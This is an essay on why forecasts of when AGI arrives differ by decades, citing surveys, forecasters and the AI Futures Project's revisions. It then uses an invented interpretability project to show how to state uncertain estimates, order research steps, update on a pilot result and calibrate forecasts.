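Tadepalli's broadest objection would apply even if all of METR's figures were correct. METR studied only AI research, and AI could outperform people at that without yet outperforming them at everything else. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from one to the other as more AI research, which superhuman AI researchers would finish quickly. People who expect AGI to take much longer often dispute this assumption. They think progress in other fields depends on data collected from the world, and that faster programming doesn't speed up that collection much.

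An AI system can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in a day and check each answer, but, in Ord's example, it can't open 100,000 unprofitable cafés to learn how to run a profitable one. Ord compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to a brilliant graduate, who might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still couldn't run a large company. He thinks the missing experience could take six months to twenty years to acquire, depending on the job.

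Superhuman AI researchers might shorten this considerably. They could look for ways to learn from fewer examples, build better simulations, or combine what thousands of copies had learned in different workplaces. But some events, such as recessions, come only about once a decade, and more copies wouldn't make the next one arrive sooner.

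## Why do current AGI forecasts differ by decades?

People who follow AI closely and have mostly read the same reports still forecast AGI dates that are decades apart. Some of the latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In the eighth survey (20 April to 11 May 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050.

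That assumption makes the forecast date earlier. Under it, the experts put the chance of AGI at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If there is a 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century, the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%).

Forecasters on Metaculus expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, their combined forecast in February 2026 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

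The forecasts with the earliest dates are from November 2026. The AI Futures Project published its forecast on the 10th, and the AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published his three days later. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, later told Patel that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Ege Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

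| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AI that meets four conditions, including robotic skill | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI that most of the panel agrees is AGI | 80% before 2100, and if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100, and if so, median 2047 |
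| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 33% within a year |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |

The first three forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic and the mathematical results of the autumn, and parts of the LEAP survey went out of date quickly. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours would require only 1.4 more doublings, which would take under six months at the faster of METR's growth rates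 and under ten months at the slower one.

Newer evidence can't explain most of the gap, though, because the gap already existed in the spring. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was about mid-2029. The LEAP experts, surveyed in the same weeks, gave a year two decades later. Kokotajlo's milestone was also harder in most respects, since LEAP's definition of AGI only requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile.

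### What the system has to do

A definition of AGI with several conditions gives a later forecast than any one condition would alone, because the system has to meet all of them. Suppose a definition has four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2030. The chance that all four are met by then is about 6%. For that chance to reach 50%, each condition would need an 84% chance of being met. In practice, better AI helps with several conditions at once, which reduces the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

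Metaculus's definition of AGI, for example, includes a condition about robots. In late 2025, Metaculus forecast that household robots able to do various chores would arrive around mid-2032, not long before its median date for AGI, 2033. The AGI date may therefore be largely a forecast about robots.

Limits on cost matter less. LEAP's AGI may cost up to five times as much as a person, while Davidson's may cost no more than a person. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training a system three times cheaper each year. If the cost of running a system fell as quickly, a fivefold reduction would take a year and a half. If only the chips got cheaper, it would take four and a half years at the long-run rate of about 30% a year. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives that rate but adds that chips have recently become more expensive. Renting Nvidia's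 H100, a chip from 2022, cost 50% more in July 2026 than in December 2025 because demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips.

Even careful forecasters sometimes use two definitions at once. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote sets it at "the top human performance". A system that wrote better contracts than 90% of lawyers, but not better than the best lawyer, could meet only the first definition.

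Other forecasts don't define AGI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". The report grades its predictions every year, and it counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that it is unclear how anyone will grade this one.

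A reader can supply a definition that a forecast is missing, but the result is then partly the reader's own forecast. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* writes out a more precise version of Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" and gives that version a probability of about 6%.

Some people who talk about AI timelines are forecasting an event rather than an ability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several such events, including the first large effects on the physical world and the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come before anyone notices it or long after AGI exists.

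### How the question is worded

Forecasts of the same event can also differ because of how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, half of the respondents estimated the probability of an event within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts.

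Both groups answered about the same milestone in the same month, so only the form of the question explains the difference. Perhaps people who see a list that ends at 50 years assume the answer should be somewhere in the middle. Respondents to the 2016 and 2022 surveys also gave later dates when the question fixed the years.

The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is larger still, and two details of the questionnaire may have contributed to it. Only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The others, just before they gave a date for all occupations, had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable, which would have made them think of the hardest case.

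A third question in the survey gives some idea of which date the researchers really believed. It asked how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened since they started working in it. Someone who has worked for ten years and thinks their area has covered 40% of the distance in that time should expect the other 60% to take 15 more years at the same pace. The median answer implied 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations. I therefore trust the date for tasks more as a summary of what researchers think. But this calculation ignores any acceleration, and it gives a date for a typical area of AI, while the other two questions depend on the most difficult area.

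LEAP had a different problem with wording. Its first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and the institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. One critic objected that even the slow scenario was too fast, which left no option for anyone who expected less progress. The slow scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. A co-author of the survey replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. The co-author added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened.

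A more serious objection was that the 23% wasn't a probability, because the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back in 2030. One forecaster might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 23% chance of changes so dramatic that everyone will choose it. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of winning the vote.

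The blogger titotal helped persuade the institute that this was an error. By December 2025 the institute had rewritten the result to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The 2050 forecast doesn't have the same fault, because the eighth survey asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. But it still forecasts when experts will agree, and they might take several years to agree about a system that already exists.

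### Is a system with 57% of AGI more than halfway there?

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors scored GPT-5 at 57% of AGI, but that doesn't necessarily mean 43% of the work, or of the time, was left.

Estimates of how long the other 43 points will take depend on the starting date used to measure progress. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop, the first 57 points took 69 years, ending with GPT-5. At that average pace, the rest would take 69 × 43 ÷ 57, or 52 years, and AGI would arrive in 2077. At the average pace since GPT-4, the rest would take about three years, and AGI would arrive in 2028. The two dates are almost half a century apart because progress was far slower from 1956 to 2023 than it has been since, and one can't tell from the score which pace will continue.

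The score also depends on how the ten areas of ability are weighted. They count equally, which is simple, but no fact about intelligence requires it. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory. A forecaster who considers that the main obstacle might give it 30% of the weight and divide the other 70% equally among the remaining nine areas. The same results would then give GPT-5 a score of 44%.

An average also lets strengths make up for gaps. A system with full marks in nine of the ten areas and no long-term memory would score 90%, but it couldn't do most jobs that take people months to learn, because it would start each day with no memory of the day before. The last ten points might take one good idea and six months, or twenty years. The scores are more useful as a profile, because a researcher can learn much more from the zero for memory than from the total.

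Two people can accept every measurement of time horizons and training computation made so far and still give AGI forecasts decades apart, because they have to guess what level of either measure would be enough for AGI.

### Does a missing ability need a new idea?

Much of the disagreement about that level concerns what today's systems lack. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought making them work would take another decade. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

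Wiblin notes that many people had said agents would need a breakthrough, such as continual learning (learning from experience while in use), before they became useful. As far as he could tell, nobody made progress on continual learning in those months. He says the agents improved because companies trained them with more data and computing power, and each step of a long task became less likely to go wrong.

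A small improvement in reliability can make an agent much more likely to complete a long task. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Someone who watched it fail two tasks out of three might have concluded that it couldn't plan, when it only needed to make fewer mistakes.

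This is a good reason not to be sure that a particular gap needs a new idea. It is a weaker reason to think that no gap does, because programming is where improvement should be easiest. A computer can check the results, and companies have worked on it harder than on anything else. Wiblin considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

Patel argues that AI research itself needs few deep ideas. Companies care whether a training method works, and he thinks the last 15 years of progress required little new theory. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Its main ingredient, a technique called attention, was already known. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, the most famous breakthrough in recent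 AI combined existing ideas. AI systems have been very good at finding such combinations in mathematics.

The example can also support the other side. Many able researchers knew the ingredients and still took two more years to combine them, and it is much easier to see afterwards which combination mattered. Toby Ord points out that AI hasn't shown it can find the important questions itself. Patel replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This reply is strongest where success is easy to recognise. A company can easily check whether a new method trains a model faster, but checking whether a model has become better at learning a job over several months is harder, so research on that kind of learning may go more slowly.

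Patel doesn't think current systems are almost AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that models still lack basic learning abilities and that it is totally wrong to think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. His early forecast for AGI depends on automated AI research supplying what they lack.

A moderate disagreement about this can produce a large difference between medians. Suppose that AGI takes three years if it needs no new idea. If it does need one, somebody has a 3% chance of completing it in any given year. The overall median then depends on how likely one thinks the second case is:

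| Chance that AGI needs a new idea | Median wait |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3 years |
| 60% | 6 years |
| 80% | 15 years |
| 100% | 23 years |

Two people who say 40% and 80% each take the other's view seriously, but their medians are 12 years apart. Something similar may be true of Erdil and Kokotajlo. When they met on Patel's podcast in late November, they mainly disagreed about the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both said the difference wasn't huge and that either number should worry people.

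### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

Several groups have forecast AGI under the Metaculus definition, so the differences between their forecasts can't come from how they define it. The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a small team of very successful forecasters, gave roughly the same chance by 2029.

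ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's own 2022 forecast was considerably later, so some of the 19-year gap reflects new evidence. 80,000 Hours also points out that Samotsvety's members know more about AI than the other superforecasters and are more likely to have joined because they think AI is important. Their knowledge should improve their forecast, but this selection could bias it.

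Selection affects almost every group of forecasters. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, most people in the 2025 benchmark survey heard about it from an AI newsletter or its social media posts, which may help explain their early dates for AGI. Grace and colleagues avoided much of this selection by surveying researchers who had published at leading conferences, and found that most kinds of researcher replied at similar rates. Even in their surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America.

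Knowing that a group is biased doesn't tell a forecaster how much to correct for it. In 2021, the median forecast for AGI of Eli Lifland, now of the AI Futures Project, was 2060, partly because he assumed that AI safety attracts people who expect AGI early. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and he moved his median to 2050. By the end of 2024 it was 2032.

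Company leaders have the most obvious motive to predict AGI soon, since doing so helps them raise money. But they have also seen systems that nobody else has, and 80,000 Hours thinks they have been among the most accurate about recent progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues sensibly argue that if nobody at the companies expected fully automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen by then. The fact that some do expect it must therefore count slightly in favour, however eager they are to believe it.

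Other motives are less clear. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. He used it to argue that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research from theft. The AI Futures Project also wants a slowdown, and an early date for AGI helps its case. People who fear AGI may exaggerate how close it is, but it is just as possible that they want a slowdown because they sincerely expect AGI soon.

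The November forecasts also influenced each other. Mowshowitz describes the new dates from Christiano and the AI Futures Project as reactions to METR's report, and Patel cites the same report near the start of his essay. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay. Someone who treats these three forecasts as independent confirmations will count much of the same evidence more than once.

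### One group's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in public more often than most, so one can check how it responds to evidence. Readers easily go wrong here by comparing different milestones. The group has forecast a superhuman coder, an Automated Coder, a superhuman AI researcher and what it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is the closest to AGI. These are its median dates for that milestone alone:

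| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The entries up to January come from the AI Futures Project's own history of its views. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both dates about a year and a half earlier. The range Lifland and colleagues gave in November suggests their medians are now close to the end of 2027 or soon after.

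The last forecast isn't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones. In August the group decided that all of its forecasts would assume companies go as fast as they technically can. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the group hadn't thought much about this before then. Its written materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some members had assumed there would be none. This change could explain part of the move to earlier dates.

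The title of the November post says that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". This is nearly a return to Kokotajlo's forecast from April 2025, when his median was 2028, but it is a new position for Lifland, whose median had never been earlier than 2031.

A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date next month already has a reason to move now. Kokotajlo's dates became later three times in a row and then earlier three times in a row, which could mean that he responds too slowly each time. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the November revisions in general. He argues that the companies had been describing their faster pace for months and that people shouldn't have needed METR to confirm it. But six revisions are too few to tell slow reactions from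 chance, and revisions in both directions are at least better than a date that only moves later.

Large shifts in AGI forecasts are less alarming than they look, because moderately strong evidence can move a median by years when a forecaster's probability is spread thinly over several decades. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving before 2028, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. Their odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the probability rises to 50%, and their median may move by five or ten years.

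The group changed its forecasts partly because estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work changed. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast two years later, partly to correct mistakes in the *AI 2027* model and partly because of "downlift", apparently METR's finding that month that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. The replacement model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes much of this delay to lower estimates of how far AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. In November 2026, METR estimated a much larger speed-up than the new model had predicted, and the group moved its dates earlier.

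The group changed one uncertain assumption, then rightly reversed the change when it found evidence against it. Readers can see this only because the group publishes its numbers and its mistakes. The reversal also means that the dates were never as certain as a specific month and year suggest. Kokotajlo's median moved by two and a half years in the nine months to January 2026, and Lifland's moved by three and a half. Both then moved back by at least as much. Anyone planning around the group's latest date should expect it to move by several years again, and it could move in either direction.

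## How should an estimate be made and stated when the error may be large?

Suppose four researchers must estimate how long they will need to fully explain how a small language model works. The model has ten million adjustable numbers and writes children's stories. Nobody has fully explained such a model before, so the team can't look up how long it takes. All the figures in this example are invented, including the records of past projects.

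### Deciding what counts as finished

"Explain fully" is too vague to forecast, so the team chooses a test. The team will write an explanation of at most 200 pages. An outside programmer who has read it but can't see the model must then write an ordinary program that picks the same next word as the model 99% of the time, on stories the team has never seen. The page limit rules out a printout of all ten million of the model's numbers, which would let the programmer reproduce the model without understanding it.

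The forecast assumes four people working full time with their present method. They plan to separate the model's internal activity into parts that each do one job, then work out how the parts interact. If they switch to another method, the outcome counts as "never by this route". Without that category, they would have to give a date for something that may not happen.

### Two records and a plan

The team finds two kinds of past project that resemble its own: working out how an undocumented computer program functions, and explaining a whole simple biological system, such as a worm's nervous system. Neither is clearly the right reference class. Programs are easier to understand than a trained model because people design them, but biologists can't inspect a worm as completely as the team can inspect the numbers in its model.

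Each record covers twenty projects that began more than ten years ago:

| Outcome | Undocumented programs | Biological systems |
|---|---|---|
| Finished within 1 year | 1 | 0 |
| Finished within 3 years | 6 | 0 |
| Finished within 5 years | 9 | 1 |
| Finished within 10 years | 12 | 3 |
| Abandoned | 7 | 12 |
| Still going | 1 | 5 |

The team guesses that the unfinished program project and one of the five unfinished biological ones will succeed. If so, 35% of the program projects and 80% of the biological ones will never succeed.

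Next, the team lists its own steps:

| Step | Average time if it works | Chance that it defeats the method |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the model's activity into parts | 1 year | 30% |
| Work out how the parts interact | 1 year | 20% |
| Write the explanation and pass the test | 1 year | 10% |

The chance that all three work is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. The team gives each step a spread of possible durations, because adding up single best guesses can be misleading. For simplicity, it assumes that each step has a constant chance per month of being finished. If the method works, the chance of completing all three steps within t years is then

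1 − e^(−t) × (1 + t + t² ÷ 2)

If the method works, the team has a 58% chance of finishing within three years. The method has only a 50% chance of working, so the overall chance is 29%. The team will probably not have finished in three years, even though the average times add up to three years.

### Combining the estimates

The team gives the three estimates equal weight and averages the probabilities for each date:

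| Estimate | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Never by this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented programs | 5% | 30% | 45% | 60% | 35% |
| Biological systems | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| The team's own steps | 4% | 29% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 3% | 20% | 31% | 42% | 55% |

The remaining 3% or so is the chance that success takes more than ten years. Averaging probabilities works even when one estimate gives a high chance of "never", which can't be averaged with a date.

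Equal weights are a judgement, but small changes to them barely affect the forecast. If the team gives its own steps half the weight and each record a quarter, the chance of "never" falls only from 55% to 54%. Leaving out the biological record lowers the chance of "never" to 42% and raises the chance of finishing within five years from 31% to 45%. A reader who wants to dispute the forecast should therefore start with that record.

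The forecast has no finite median, because the method will more likely than not never work. If it does work, the median is about three and a half years, with an 80% interval from a little over one year to nine and a half. Someone who asked for a single number and heard "three and a half years" would badly misunderstand the forecast. The team could instead say this:

> With four people and our present method, we have about a one in five chance of finishing within three years, and two in five within ten. It is slightly more likely than not that this method will never succeed.

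The rounding is deliberate, since nobody can tell a 20% chance from a 22% one with evidence like this.

### Which step should come first?

The order in which researchers do a project's steps affects how soon they learn whether the project is hopeless. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) recommends starting with the step that gives the most information per unit of time about whether the project can succeed.

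Suppose a different project needs a large dataset and a new training method, and the researchers can work on either first. The dataset takes eight months and has a 95% chance of working. The training method takes two months to test and has a 50% chance. If either fails, the project ends.

| Order | Expected time spent |
|---|---|
| Dataset first | 8 + 0.95 × 2 = 9.9 months |
| Training method first | 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6 months |

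The chance of success is 47.5% in either order. Testing the method first saves almost four months on average, because half the time the researchers never have to collect the dataset. Many people would start by collecting the dataset, since they know how to do that and it feels like progress.

Sometimes, however, it is better to start with an easier step. In one of Steinhardt's examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Starting with the easy task saves an average of 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, because if it fails, there is no need to attempt the hard one. Starting with the hard task saves only 0.6 × 30 = 18 minutes.

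With many steps, comparing every possible order takes too long. Steinhardt's shortcut is to calculate a failure rate for each step and start with the highest:

failure rate = −ln(chance of success) ÷ time

In the dataset example, the shortcut gives 0.35 a month for the training method and 0.006 for the dataset. For the 30-minute and four-hour tasks, it gives 0.21 and 0.23 an hour. This narrowly reverses the earlier answer, but the order hardly matters when two steps are this close. The answers differ because the shortcut assumes that a failure can become apparent at any point during a task, while the first calculation assumes that it appears only at the end.

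Researchers can often learn whether a step will work without completing it. They could inspect a few thousand examples before collecting millions. They could also replace a difficult component with a version that uses information the real one wouldn't have, to test whether the rest of the system would be good enough. Steinhardt calls this de-risking, and he recommends doing it for every part of a project before finishing any of them.

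The evidence that this makes research faster is mostly his own experience. He made little progress for over a year, then adopted the approach and finished about one project every four months, though he says other changes also helped. The arithmetic doesn't depend on his experience, but researchers rarely know the probabilities well enough to identify more than the obvious cases.

### Updating on a result

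The team explaining the language model is most likely to fail at the first step, so it plans a two-month pilot to try separating the activity of one layer into parts. Before starting, it writes down what would count as a pass and how likely a pass is. It estimates an 80% chance of passing if the method will eventually work. If the method will never work, it still estimates a 30% chance, because one layer may be easier than the whole model.

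The team then runs the pilot, which passes. The odds that the method will work were 45 to 55, and they become

(0.45 × 0.8) : (0.55 × 0.3) = 0.36 : 0.165

This is a probability of 69%. A failure would have lowered it to 19%. If the pilot gives no information about speed, every chance of finishing changes in the same proportion:

| | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Never by this route |
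|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 20% | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| After a pass | 30% | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| After a failure | 8% | 13% | 18% | 81% |

The forecast now has a median, between five and six years. The team had learned only one moderately informative thing, but a reader who saw only the medians would think it had changed its mind completely, from "never" to under six years.

Writing down the probabilities in advance makes it harder for the team to decide after a failure that the pilot didn't matter. Still, a failed experiment may rule out only one way of carrying out an idea. Steinhardt advises finding out why something failed before giving up on the approach, since the cause may or may not affect other versions. If a programming mistake caused the failure, the 19% would be too low.

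The team can list other observations that would change its forecast. If another group fully explained a smaller model with the same method, the chance of "never" should fall. If the number of parts grew much faster than the size of the layer, both that chance and the expected time should rise. If an AI system could reliably identify what each part does, it might cut the second step from a year to weeks, but it wouldn't help if the first step were impossible.

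### What improves a forecast?

Combining several people's forecasts usually helps because some of their errors cancel. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compared his own and other groups' forecasts of AI performance on two benchmarks, one of competition mathematics problems and the other of multiple-choice exam questions. The Metaculus crowd did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt, who came second. One would hope that a combined forecast beats a well-informed individual's, as it did here, but two benchmarks are too few to establish much.

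What kind of person makes the estimate may matter less than one would expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress, and averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. The guesses of Kahneman's textbook team had the same problem.

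Forecasts should at least start out independent. The four researchers should write down their probabilities separately, before any discussion, and someone outside the project should do the same. If the most senior person speaks first, all four forecasts may reflect that person's opinion.

Many people also need to give wider intervals. Carlini asked his readers for 90% ranges on programming contests, and at most half of those ranges could turn out right, even though anyone unsure could have answered "0% to 100%". He found similar overconfidence in all his questions. For example, a few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion, although prices in the industry were changing very quickly.

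If ranges that people call 90% intervals contain the answer half the time, a rough calculation suggests they should be about 2.4 times as wide, because on a bell curve a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations from the centre and a 50% interval extends 0.67. For durations, it makes sense to widen the range on a logarithmic scale. A range of two to eight years, which is a factor of two either side of four years, then becomes nine months to 22 years.

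That factor does not suit every forecaster. The AI researchers whose 2016 forecasts Alexander graded had already made their ranges wide enough. The right correction for a particular forecaster depends on how often their own intervals have contained the answer, which they can only learn by recording their forecasts and checking them against the outcomes.

One common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 30% chance scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. If they believe 30%, their expected score is 0.21. Stating 10% or 50% instead would raise it to 0.25, so they can expect a better score by saying what they believe.

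The team explaining the model may have to wait ten years to find out whether its main forecast was right. It can learn sooner by also forecasting smaller results, such as the outcome of the pilot and the date of the first completed step. Accurate short-term forecasts wouldn't prove that the ten-year forecast was good, but consistently finishing two-month tasks late would be a useful warning.

### Forecasts of more than ten years

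There is little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned one. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from these studies.

Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means access for thousands, millions or billions of people. Others are precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, but most of the forecasters gave no probabilities. Someone whose forecasts come true half the time is well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure.

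A good score may mean only that the questions were easy, so a forecast needs a baseline, such as a simple extension of the old trend. Muehlhauser rarely found such comparisons. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check their forecasts, so the participants had little reason to try hard. These problems limit what we can learn from the studies, but they don't show that forecasting beyond ten years is impossible.

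Some better evidence has appeared since. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for forecasts about world politics, some of which covered 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, his reply to commentators, Tetlock wrote that he was surprised the specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons lasted as far out as 25 years.

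Expertise can be useful over decades in some subjects, but Tetlock and his co-authors chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a fair chance. In 1988, a specialist could name the countries with nuclear programmes and count how many had already built a bomb. Someone forecasting a new kind of AI has no comparable list, and the pace of research may change several times in 25 years, so we shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

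### Planning for a range of 3 to 100 years

Toby Ord thinks people should respond to this uncertainty by planning for a wide range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, he forecasts when AI will both be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were bad and have doubled the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval is 3 to 100 years away.

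Ord gives two reasons for such a wide interval. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Many of them also have wide distributions, even if they are known for a single date. For example, he reads Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast as giving a 28% chance of such AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. On this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 35% chance of planning for the right one.

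The first reason is weaker if some forecasters deserve more trust than others. But we can't yet tell from short-range accuracy whose long-range forecasts to trust, so Ord seems right that nobody should dismiss either side.

Ord suggests protecting against an early arrival of transformative AI while also making investments that take years to produce results. For example, a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives a 20% chance of transformative AI within that time. Even if its arrival would make the book worthless, the book keeps 80% of its expected value, so he no longer thinks there is no time to write another.

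The same calculation shows how much a change in the forecast matters. If a five-year project is worthless when AI arrives first, it has to be this much better than one that pays off immediately:

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Expected value left | How much better the project must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 20% | 5 times |

Starting a research field or training new researchers could easily be twice as valuable as the best short-term alternative, so Ord's advice doesn't depend on his median being right. His advice is much harder to defend for someone in the last row.

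Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. He put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He argued that work aimed at early arrival does more good because fewer people are doing it, the danger is greater, and it's easier to plan for a world that resembles today's.

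Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its publisher calls rough, argues that the timeline on which someone can do the most good depends on what they have to offer. Researchers who could start work on preventing an AI takeover immediately may do the most good if AI arrives within a few years. Donors may do more good if it arrives closer to ten years from now, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. Work on improving the future once people have avoided a takeover probably matters most if AI takes more than ten years.

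A wide range can become an excuse for doing nothing. A minister who hears "3 to 100 years" may pick a convenient date or wait until experts agree. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, and it should start building barriers against the lava in case the eruption is ten years away. Waiting for certainty won't work, because the uncertainty will probably last until it's too late to do much.

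A harder objection to answer is that a very wide range makes it easy to ignore strong new evidence. Ord gave the same median in July 2026, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. Suppose those results are three times as likely if transformative AI will arrive within five years as if it won't. His 20% chance of arrival within five years should then rise to 43%, and his median should move from 2038 to about 2033. The chance of waiting more than a century would fall only from 10% to 7%, so the range would stay very wide even though the advice for the next five years had changed a lot.

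In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, mainly because AI systems had become much better at large software tasks whose results are easy to check. This update multiplied the odds by a little under 2.4. Readers who think those tasks deserve less weight, because most work is harder to check, can say what factor they would use instead.
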